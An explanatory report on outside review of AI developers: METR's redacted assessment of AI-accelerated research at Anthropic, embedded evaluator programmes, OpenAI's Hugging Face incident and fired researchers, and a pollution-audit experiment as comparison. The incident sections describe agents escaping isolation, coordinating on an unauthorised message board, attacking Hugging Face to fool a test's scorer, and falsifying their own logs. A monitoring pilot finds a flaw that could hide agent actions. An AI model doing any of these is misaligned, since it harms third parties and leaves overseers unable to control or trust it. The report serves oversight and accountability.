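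When METR included models from all developers, the estimate dropped to 1.4. Bot Mutiny describes two explanations that METR considered. The index may have understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were, which would make the later rise look too steep. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case combining all developers' models could distort the comparison. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani report METR's further caveat that the acceleration may apply only to tasks that a computer can grade. Research also includes messier work, such as deciding which experiment is worth doing.

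The benchmark analysis alone is therefore weak support for a doubling. METR also drew on evidence that the public cannot see. It judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not be surprising. The team remained divided, though METR said that "most" of the staff on the project accepted the estimate.

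According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and this makes the conclusion somewhat more credible. METR explained that such an acceleration would have been surprising because research usually brings diminishing returns and depends on ever more computing power. The evidence apparently moved the team away from its earlier view, which lessens the concern that a group studying catastrophic risks could be inclined to find alarming results.

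METR then had to decide how much of the acceleration was due to AI. Developers usually improve their models partly by using more computing power in training, so AI would not be needed to explain the acceleration if Anthropic had started increasing that power faster. METR was confident that it had not. Other explanations were harder to exclude. One employee thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but that they tried far more of them with AI. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much AI had contributed.

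METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but that other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. It said this judgement was substantially uncertain. AI contributed mostly by assisting researchers, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

METR also looked for bottlenecks that might slow progress over the next 12 months, such as a shortage of data or computing power for experiments, and found no evidence of significant ones. But its view changed several times as it received more detailed information, so it was not confident in this answer either. A reviewer with less access or less time might have published one of the earlier answers.

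### Whether METR contradicted Anthropic

"Around twice" and "not yet by a factor of 2" are compatible because Anthropic and METR made different comparisons. Anthropic compared its research with what it could do without AI. METR compared the growth of Anthropic's models' abilities with growth in an earlier period, and other changes, such as hiring, had also contributed to that growth.

METR's two estimates make it possible to convert one measure roughly into the other. Let *r* be the present rate of progress as a multiple of the earlier rate. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then without AI the rate would have risen only to 1 + 0.2 × (*r* − 1). The speed-up due to AI is

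*r* ÷ (1 + 0.2 × (*r* − 1))

| Present rate, compared with the earlier period | Rate without AI's contribution | Speed-up due to AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.06 | 1.23 |
| 1.9 | 1.18 | 1.61 |
| 2 | 1.20 | 1.67 |
| 3 | 1.40 | 2.14 |

By METR's central estimates, AI had made progress about 1.67 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. This agrees with Anthropic's public statement in August and with the September system card's figure of at least 1.5. For AI alone to have doubled the rate of progress, the overall rate would have to be about 2.67 times the old one, which METR thought was possible but not the most likely. If AI accounted for only half of the acceleration, the central estimate would fall to 1.33.

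The figure would be higher if the calculation accounted for the fact that Anthropic's researchers already had some help from AI during the baseline period, March 2024 to October 2025. If AI had been making their work 20% faster in those months, the total speed-up would be 1.67 × 1.2, or 2.0. METR's evidence therefore doesn't show that Anthropic's claim was false, but the claim could easily be false under slightly different assumptions.

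METR took a similar view in a companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read the assessment and Anthropic's policy and wrote, in a comment quoted by thezvi, that the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" appeared to have been crossed already.

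These judgements about the threshold matter more than whether the factor is 1.9 or 2.1. A threshold is useful as a warning only if someone notices when a company reaches it. Because the measurements are so imprecise, a company that waits for clear proof of a doubling will probably pass the threshold well before it admits it.

### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Their agreement let Anthropic remove any non-public information from the published version, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any of METR's findings depended significantly on the missing material. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by disclosing that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for those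 conclusions.

METR also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect. According to thezvi, the material Anthropic removed included METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks, so readers have to take one of the most worrying findings largely on trust.

The missing evidence might not have settled the matter, because much of it had several plausible interpretations and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine it. This ambiguity is also why the redactions matter, since readers have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty. If the evidence had been one decisive measurement, they would only have had to trust that METR reported it honestly. METR acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal" for questions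 this important.

Six weeks earlier, Cotra (2026) had argued against this kind of reliance in a personal essay, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. She proposed a standard she called evidence transparency, under which outside scientists would have to trust that an evaluator was not lying but would see enough of the evidence to form their own views. She thought METR's report on the Hugging Face hacking incident had come fairly close. METR wrote that its assessment of Anthropic did not meet the standard.

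She argued that the standard would let companies learn from one another's safety practices, let scientists outside the industry take part in the debate, and let readers tell competent evaluators from lenient ones. The first argument is weak here because the evidence concerned ways to make AI progress faster, which a competitor might copy. The other two still apply. Readers will find it much harder to tell whether METR did good work when most of its best evidence is missing.

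### Anthropic's defence and the replies

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who is responsible for its scaling policy, responded on the day METR published. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his post. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, though it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said that an account of what was driving the acceleration would be commercially sensitive and might provide "a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the risks that worried METR.

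This argument is reasonable, since anyone who believes METR's warning about faster progress has a reason to want the methods kept secret. But it applies much better to some kinds of evidence than to others. A description of a new training technique would help a competitor, while the results of a staff survey probably would not. People outside Anthropic cannot tell how much of the missing evidence was of each kind. Outsiders had the same difficulty with the US Navy's ship inspections in 2008, when the Navy's reason for secrecy was plausible but also convenient.

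McCandlish's agreement with METR also does not count as an admission against Anthropic's interests. The company was planning to sell shares to the public later in November, in what could be the largest such sale ever, according to NDTV. Investors might welcome the news that it was improving its products twice as fast, even if other people found it frightening. The published version served Anthropic's interest in releasing the conclusion and its commercial interest in withholding the methods.

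Critics wanted someone outside Anthropic and METR to see the full record. The blogger thezvi would have preferred fewer redactions, but thought the report was worth having if it could not be published without them. He supported the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full record. Members of Congress had similar access in the 1990 review of nuclear warheads, when they could compare the secret and public versions. A subpoena would let outsiders judge whether the redactions were necessary without making the evidence public.

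Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, considered the finding significant despite the redactions and METR's limited access. Brinsa was more critical, writing that Anthropic had kept control of the evidence, although METR kept control of its conclusions. McCandlish promised that in the coming weeks Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its pace, including where it stood against its scaling policy, along with new safety and security measures. He added that the company was still weighing the pros and cons of the redactions.

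### The embedded team

McCandlish stressed that this project was separate from Anthropic's new programme of embedded evaluators and had begun well before it. On 15 October, two weeks before METR finished collecting evidence, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees access close to that of its own staff. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, they received company computers, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic also encouraged its staff to share information with the six METR employees as they would with colleagues working on the same risks.

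The main advantage of this arrangement is that evaluators can look for things they did not know to ask about. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) argues that outsiders need employee-like access to assess how companies use AI internally. In recent incidents, internal models had evaded monitoring and escaped the isolated environments meant to contain them. According to the paper, earlier pilots at Anthropic and OpenAI showed that such reviews were feasible and valuable, though the pilots did not cover every important part of internal use.

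The six evaluators belong to the highest of three tiers, which UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* describes.

| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest, which includes SecureBio | Enough for a narrow review | Only with Anthropic's permission |
| Middle | More information | Without Anthropic's approval |
| Highest, so far only METR | Close to an employee's | Without approval, but Anthropic can ask for some kinds of information to be removed |

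In the highest tier, Anthropic can ask METR to remove only narrow categories of information, such as customer data, legally privileged information and details of a model's internal design. METR can publicly describe what kind of information it removed and say whether it thinks the removal was justified. In the earlier project, Anthropic could remove anything that was not already public.

The new rules would probably have let METR publish more of its November assessment. Surveys and staff numbers, for example, are not details of a model's architecture. How much more depends on how broadly Anthropic interprets that category, since techniques that make training more efficient often involve the design of the model. METR's right to object in public gives Anthropic a reason to interpret the category narrowly.

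Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station permanent inspectors at the largest banks. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, thought the comparison counted against Anthropic. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he pointed out that large banks get teams of inspectors with rotating staff and decades of experience. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he wrote. He said they would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents and would inevitably leave some things unexamined. He wanted Anthropic to add evaluators as its models became more capable.

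METR's project gives a rough idea of what six people can do. Two and a half people working for eleven weeks, or about 28 person-weeks, produced an uncertain answer to one main question. Six people working all year, with no holidays or other work, could carry out about 11 investigations of that size. This is far too few to cover every model, safeguard and incident at a company like Anthropic, so Krell is right that they cannot audit all of it.

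Evaluators can be useful without examining everything. If Anthropic's staff cannot predict which records the evaluators will open, they have a reason to keep all of them accurate. Employee-level access also lets evaluators check a safeguard themselves instead of relying on what its owners believe about it. An embedded evaluator who tested Anthropic's filters for chemical and biological weapons might have found the eleven-month gap in an afternoon, but a team of six would first have had to choose that test over hundreds of others.

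## OpenAI, its outside investigators and three dismissed researchers, 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, was testing AI agents on cybersecurity tasks when they got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. An agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out a task in many steps without a person directing each step. OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the agents' records, and published its own report alongside theirs on 26 August. Around the start of October, it dismissed the researchers' technical contact and two of that employee's colleagues. METR's work at Anthropic had shown how much a reviewer depends on what the company lets it publish. After the dismissals, it was also uncertain whether OpenAI employees could safely talk to reviewers.

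### The terms of the August investigation

In July, OpenAI (2026) announced its own inquiry, with outside advisers and oversight by its Safety and Security Committee. The security firm CrowdStrike helped to validate the key findings, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. In late July, METR proposed that AI companies log such incidents and that independent researchers investigate the most serious, or at least review the company's investigation. The Decoder reported that METR wanted these inquiries to establish what "motives" had driven the agents and how training had produced those motives.

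On 29 July OpenAI agreed to a narrower investigation. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR carried it out with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, who worked under contract to METR. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) lists the seven questions they could address. Six resembled questions in METR's proposal, such as what the agents did, how they reasoned and whether they tried to conceal it. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the test itself had contributed to the misbehaviour.

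The agreement excluded three other questions that METR had proposed: whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. It also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach and the planned repairs. The report could therefore explain much of what had happened in July without establishing whether OpenAI was any safer in August.

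METR took no payment, but the team used about $400,000 of free credits to run OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report except a broad description of the scope and terms. The team's private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' written reasoning. OpenAI allowed the team to publish 30 verbatim, and the team paraphrased some of the others, marking where it did so. Wijk and colleagues wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. The terms had been stricter in June, when METR (2026) disclosed that its evaluation of a model called GPT-5.6 Sol needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal staff before publication.

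OpenAI also commented on the August draft, and the team changed some of its structure, emphasis and tone in response. Wijk and colleagues knew that their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and admitted that this affected their judgement calls in drafting and redaction. They stood by their conclusions, but even unpaid reviewers have a reason to be gentle if they hope to be invited back.

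### Six days with the agents' records

The team originally had two days at OpenAI's offices. It worked from about 285 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning. OpenAI had selected them by searching for signs of the intrusion, so agents that had done something else were less likely to be included. This made the sample a poor basis for judging how many agents had joined the attack. In its drafts, the team pointed out the gaps, and OpenAI invited it back twice in August, for six days in total.

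On the last visit OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, which it had found with a simple search for agents that had used an unauthorised message board. The team already had some of these transcripts. It also had the contents of the board, more than 70,000 messages and files. During that visit the team learned that a word it had taken for a phase of a project usually referred to one agent, which had organised much of the other agents' work. If the investigation had ended after two days, the team would have published at least one basic misreading.

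To check whether the transcripts were complete, the team picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. It concluded that the agents in its dataset accounted for well over 95% of activity on the board. A sample of 100 cannot support a much stronger claim, because even if the team had traced every message, the missing share could still have been as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. The check also compared two sets of records from OpenAI, so it could not reveal anything missing from both.

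The team could request data but could not search OpenAI's systems. It also could not run the model mainly responsible for the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated it. OpenAI said its own researchers could not use the model either. The team spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

The three investigators had six days to review over a thousand transcripts, many of them millions of words long, so they delegated most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident. One agent overlooked a large amount of data, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. A third summarised a deceptive act without making clear that it was malicious. Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that the model had deliberately misled them, though they saw no specific case of this.

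The transcripts were not entirely reliable either, because in about 7% of them agents had falsified some entries about their own actions, apparently as small experiments. The Rogers Commission had settled contradictions about the *Challenger* launch by trusting documents written beforehand over later testimony, but Wijk and colleagues had to consider that the agents they were investigating might have altered the documents.

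### What the outsiders corrected

The most conspicuous correction was to the size of the attack. According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), people had believed that one or two agents were responsible. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 had used the message board and about 700 of them had joined the attack.

Wijk and colleagues also revised the explanation of why OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had reported in July that the agents wanted to steal the solutions to a cybersecurity test. Wijk and colleagues thought the agents had mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scoring worked, so that they could fool it. The motive affects what a company should do next, because better protection for the answers would do little to stop agents that were trying to deceive the scorer.

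Both accounts attributed the incident mainly to an unreleased research model, which OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. Their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate investigations would be, because both used OpenAI's records and OpenAI had the outsiders' findings while it was completing its own report. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims.

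OpenAI disclosed an important finding that the outside investigators could not pursue. The behaviour behind the attack had emerged more than two months earlier, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*, but the investigators' agreed questions covered only events from 26 June. Several OpenAI researchers had told them that models had been improvising unauthorised message boards since at least May, which the records they were allowed to examine could not have shown. The investigators included this account in a footnote.

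### The pilot inside OpenAI

METR and Redwood also tested a different arrangement at OpenAI that summer. From 21 July to 11 August, each sent one researcher to examine the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents. They published a summary on 22 October. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the two researchers had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. OpenAI staff accompanied them on site, and they worked on company devices that never left the building.

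The researchers wanted to know how much of the agents' activity OpenAI monitored and whether an agent could avoid being monitored. They estimated that only 75% to 94% of internal traffic from its more powerful models was eligible for monitoring, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system*. The rest was outside the system even if no agent tried to evade it. They also found several vulnerabilities, including one that could have let an agent hide hundreds of its recent actions from monitoring.

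OpenAI said it had fixed every vulnerability that affected its working safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this. OpenAI was also expanding the system during the pilot, so by the time the estimate became public, it described a version at least ten weeks old.

OpenAI received a 61-page report, but METR and Redwood had agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what it had removed. In this respect the pilot was less open than the August investigation, even though the researchers had seen more of OpenAI's systems. The summary shows that the monitor had serious holes, but readers cannot tell whether it includes the worst one. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future.

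### How three researchers lost their jobs

Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang worked on safety at OpenAI. Before joining, they helped write a paper arguing that AI developers should keep their models' written reasoning readable, because it offers a rare view of how a model reaches a decision. In the summer of 2026, people at several AI companies were discussing new designs that would let a model reason for longer while writing less down. Greenblatt drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs, and Balesni shared it with colleagues at OpenAI. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, Hindustan Times' reprint of a Wall Street Journal article, gives the fullest account of what followed.

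Balesni and others wrote a similar proposal. He said that OpenAI authorised him to discuss it with Greenblatt and that he first removed the company's secrets. On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6 Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but made less of its thinking visible. OpenAI started an investigation to find the source.

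OpenAI's security staff called in Korbak, Balesni and Wang and asked them to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of the three had exchanged disappearing messages with Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. A week later the company dismissed all three in simultaneous meetings. According to Balesni, the investigators had named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to The Information.

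The three gave different reasons for their dismissal in statements quoted by the newsletter Understanding AI. Korbak had been the technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators. He wrote that OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR, and added that "talking to METR was my job". He has said that he used both Signal and OpenAI's internal Slack to communicate with Greenblatt.

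Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He understood this as an accusation of leaking, which he denies. Wang wrote that the only reason OpenAI gave for dismissing her was that she had accessed an executive's email. OpenAI had given her this access for recruiting, and she said she had asked the company to remove it nearly a year earlier. She wrote that she opened a sensitive message by mistake and told the executive within minutes.

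After the three published a letter to OpenAI's board and safety committees, the company's research leaders replied on 9 October with a statement, which ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026) reproduces. They claimed that the three had violated "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that OpenAI's investigation had found a significant breach of trust beyond what the letter described. They denied that OpenAI had dismissed anyone for raising safety concerns. A spokeswoman later told the Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. She also said the company had no problem with Wang's access to the email itself, so it is unclear what OpenAI thinks Wang did wrong.

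| Claim | Support for it |
|---|---|
| OpenAI dismissed all three around the start of October | Both sides agree |
| Working with METR was part of Korbak's job | OpenAI had named him to the team, according to the Journal |
| Korbak used Signal to talk to Greenblatt | Korbak says so himself |
| OpenAI authorised Balesni's discussions with Greenblatt | Balesni's word |
| The three mishandled sensitive information | OpenAI's word, without published details; all three deny sharing confidential information outside the company |
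| There was a further breach of trust | OpenAI's word, without published details |
| OpenAI dismissed them for pressing it on safety | The researchers' belief, which OpenAI denies |

The denials on both sides are weak evidence. As Understanding AI points out, a company that had retaliated against its critics would have strong incentives not to admit it. An employee who had leaked a secret would probably deny it too. Both accounts could also be partly true, if a researcher broke a rule that OpenAI would have overlooked in a less troublesome employee. To test this, an investigator would need to know how the company treated other staff who used Signal for work or opened an email by mistake.

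The messages might settle what information left the company, but nobody can check them if they have disappeared. Korbak defended disappearing messages as ordinary security practice in Silicon Valley, and they do protect a conversation from someone who later steals a phone. In this case, they may also have erased proof that OpenAI's staff leaked something, or proof that would have cleared them.

Korbak said that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outside organisations or raise safety concerns. This is a second-hand report from an interested party, but the fear would be reasonable even if OpenAI was right to dismiss him. Employees know that OpenAI dismissed a colleague whose job was to talk to reviewers, that he says the reason was how he talked to them, and that the company has not explained what he did wrong. A cautious employee would talk to reviewers less. In their letter, the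 researchers asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations, so that, in the words thezvi quotes, "no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are".

### The contracts of November

In September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that outside evaluators would get "employee-like access". On 16 November OpenAI announced the first contracts, with four organisations, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

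| Assessor | What it will examine | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would detect this | Six people for four months; OpenAI approves in advance which staff they can speak to |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error | METR sets its own priorities, but only within that run |
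| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's tests for problems such as deception | Six weeks from early December; no published results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some |

These terms give the assessors much less access than an employee has. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* acknowledges that its own access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomed the four projects as a first step but noted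 that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* had recommended continuous assessment with detailed public reports at least every three months, but Apollo's contract ends after four months and Transluce's after six weeks.

In October, METR wrote that independent experiments on unreleased models would "ideally have codebase and infrastructure access comparable to" that of an employee studying similar questions, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). In that passage, METR was describing access to code and computer systems, and did not specify which employees reviewers should be able to question or whether managers may know about those conversations. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's project was narrower than METR had proposed.

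Transluce's contract has some useful protections. OpenAI pays only for computing power, equipment and workspace. Transluce will publish which requests for access OpenAI granted or refused and how those decisions affected its conclusions. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee will receive the full findings, including those about internal models, and Transluce can take disputes to it directly. The committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, so it gives some protection against the managers whose work is under review. It helps outside readers less, because they will see results only for models that OpenAI has released, and the Hugging Face attack came mainly from a model it had not released.

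### Private interviews

Apollo's terms restrict the assessors' contact with employees. The assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone who approaches them without the company's approval. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the approved list.

That does not help an employee who wants to raise a problem without her manager knowing. Allan McDonald disclosed Thiokol's objections to the *Challenger* launch by coming uninvited to a closed session of the Rogers Commission. Under a rule like Apollo's, the commissioners would have had to involve NASA before hearing him. An employee in his position might reasonably stay silent, and the reviewers would not learn of the problem. Von Arx argued that conversations with staff matter because employees can point out a reviewer's blind spots.

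Apollo also cannot publish information from a conversation with an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. There is a good case for this rule, since employees can be mistaken, especially about systems they don't work on, and a company that confirms a false statement in writing can't later blame the error on a junior engineer. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

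A request for confirmation may identify the witness. If three of the approved employees work on a particular safeguard, and Apollo asks OpenAI to confirm that the safeguard failed in September, OpenAI would have three possible sources to consider. Apollo could reduce this risk by asking OpenAI to confirm many statements at once, most of them from documents, and by first asking several people about the same fact. METR took a similar precaution at Anthropic in 2025, when it asked to question employees privately.

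### Protecting secrets without deterring witnesses

OpenAI has legitimate reasons to control these conversations. Companies fear that evaluators could take what they learn to a competitor, and a new model design may be worth billions of dollars. During the Hugging Face investigation, Mia Glaese, the vice president responsible for research and safety, wanted to be sure that outside groups could not see OpenAI's intellectual property. Korbak said he had warned colleagues that METR would not get enough access. Both concerns were reasonable, and a company can address much of Glaese's by placing the restrictions on reviewers, as OpenAI did in the summer pilot when it kept the equipment on its premises and accompanied the visitors. If an employee tells such a reviewer too much, the reviewer is still bound by a contract, unlike a reporter.

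Anthropic sets limits by subject on what its staff should share with METR's embedded team, and excludes categories such as model architectures. This is easier to follow than a list of approved people, because an engineer knows in advance what she may discuss. But it would not have resolved the dispute at OpenAI, where the researchers worried mainly about the design of the models. That design most needed an independent opinion, but it was close to what the company most wanted to keep secret.

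Reviewers can sometimes avoid this problem by measuring a design's effect without describing the design. According to Understanding AI, OpenAI itself disclosed that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models. Nobody could copy the model from that statement. A reviewer could test such a claim on the model and publish how often a monitor missed bad intentions.

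Reviewers and staff also need an approved channel that managers can't routinely read. The reviewers, or a board committee, could keep a sealed record of their conversations and open it only if there were specific evidence of a leak. This would be less private than disappearing messages, and some employees would not trust it. But if Korbak and Greenblatt had used such a channel, OpenAI could have found out, without searching anyone's phone, whether they had discussed its secrets, and Korbak could have pointed to the record in his defence.

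## Who appoints and pays the reviewer

Anthropic and OpenAI each chose the outside organisations that examined them in 2026. A company that chooses its reviewer can pick a lenient one, but single cases can't show how much that matters, because nobody knows what a different reviewer would have found. The best evidence comes from *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that randomly varied who hired and paid pollution auditors. Other engineers then repeated some of the measurements, which showed how often auditors had passed plants that broke pollution limits.

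### Auditors hired by the plants they audit

The Gujarat High Court introduced the audits in 1996. Each year a plant with high pollution potential had to hire an auditor, who visited three times, measured pollutants in its air and water, and reported to the plant and the state's pollution control board. The board could close a plant or cut off its water and electricity.

The written rules were strict. Audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and an auditor that filed false reports could lose its certificate. But plants paid only about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees. Many auditors presumably skipped some measurements, much as QinetiQ approved the Nimrod's safety case without reading BAE's reports.

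The experiment covered 473 plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions of Gujarat in 2009 and 2010. According to a research summary by Duflo and colleagues, 240 plants kept the old system and 233 got a new one with four changes. The researchers assigned the auditors at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings. In the second year the researchers also tied pay to accuracy, paying the most accurate half of the auditors 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

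Near the end of the second year, engineers also repeated readings at some plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. The table combines results for eight pollutants.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings over the limit, according to the engineers | 44.3% | 38.5% |
| Readings over the limit, according to the auditors | 15.5% | 33.1% |
| False-pass rate, at least | 65% | 14% |

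The false-pass rates in the last row follow from the two rows above it. Under the old system, auditors passed at least 28.8 of every 44.3 readings that were over the limit. The true rate would be higher if auditors had also failed some readings that were within the limit. Duflo and colleagues estimate that false reports of compliance fell by about 80%.

For particulates, a harmful air pollutant, the old system was even worse. Auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit, but the engineers found that only 41% did. At most 44% of the favourable reports were therefore true, so a favourable report could raise a reader's confidence that a plant complied from 41% to 44% at most. The auditors also placed 73% of plants just under the limit, between 75% and 100% of it, where the engineers found only 19%. They apparently chose numbers that would pass without being so low that they attracted attention.

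Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 active in the second year. They reported more violations at plants in the new system than in the old one. The improvement therefore did not depend on replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

### Why the plants polluted less

Average pollution at plants in the new system fell by 0.21 standard deviations. Almost all the reduction came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance.

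The board's penalties probably explain this pattern. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in under 10% of cases where it found a plant polluting at less than 1.5 times the limit, but in over 70% of cases where it found pollution at more than ten times the limit. A plant slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest audit, so it had little reason to clean up.

The experiment tested all the changes together, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but the researchers had not introduced it at random. Duflo and colleagues argued that each change depended on the others. If a central fund pays the auditor but the plant still chooses, the plant can pick a lenient one. If someone else assigns the auditor but the fee is too low, the auditor will skip the measurements. And if nobody checks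 the work, an auditor can accept a higher fee and work the same way as before.

The researchers tentatively estimated that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of about $7,300. The state government adopted the reforms in January 2015, after the experiment ended.

### What carries over to AI

The experiment shows that when a company chooses and pays its own auditor, favourable reports can be nearly worthless, even if the auditor could lose its certificate. It also shows that good access does not guarantee accurate reports. Gujarat's auditors could enter the plants and sample their chimneys, which is better access than most reviewers of AI developers have had.

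The size of the effect probably does not carry over to AI reviewers. Gujarat's auditors competed on price and had little public reputation to protect, whereas METR takes no payment from the companies it reviews and publishes under its own name. In 2026 it declined to endorse one of Anthropic's arguments. But METR still needs the companies' permission to enter and could lose it, and the investigators of the Hugging Face attack admitted that the hope of future invitations had affected what they wrote.

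The reviewers also measure different things. An engineer can return to a chimney two weeks later and get a comparable number, but no repeat measurement can check the claim that a model's risk of causing a catastrophe is low. An accuracy bonus would also be hard to design, because the truth might emerge years later or never.

Many of the facts underneath such a claim can be checked twice, however. A second team could test whether a filter was switched on, recalculate the share of traffic that a company monitors, or rerun a benchmark. If it repeated a random 20% of a reviewer's checks, a reviewer who had made up one result would have a 20% chance of exposure. One who had made up five would have a chance of

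1 − 0.8⁵ = 67%

This would catch fabrication and carelessness, but it would not catch a reviewer who ran every test honestly and drew too comfortable a conclusion.

Random assignment also works best with many auditors and many clients. The experiment had 42 active audit firms in its first year, but only a few organisations can assess a leading AI developer, and they need weeks to learn how the company works. Duflo and colleagues suggested that assigning auditors for longer than a year may be better where they must learn a client's books.

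### Illinois and its annual audit

Illinois has the first American law that requires AI developers to undergo independent audits. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). California and New York already had transparency and reporting rules for large AI developers, but neither required an annual audit.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets rules for companies with annual revenues above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must publish and follow a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. From 1 January 2028, each must also hire an outside auditor every year to check its compliance.

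The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment must not depend on the result. These rules prohibit a fee for a favourable report, but they don't remove the more ordinary pressure on auditors, who could lose next year's contract if they are critical. Gujarat's old system at least limited how long a plant could keep the same auditor.

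| | Gujarat, old system | Gujarat, new system | Illinois, from 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor? | The plant | A random draw | The developer |
| Who pays? | The plant | A central fund | The developer |
| Limit on keeping one auditor | Three years in a row | A new draw each year | None |
| Does anyone repeat the auditor's work? | Rarely | Yes, 20% of readings | Not required |
| Penalty for a false report | The auditor can lose its certificate | The same, plus lower pay in the second year for inaccuracy | None for the auditor |

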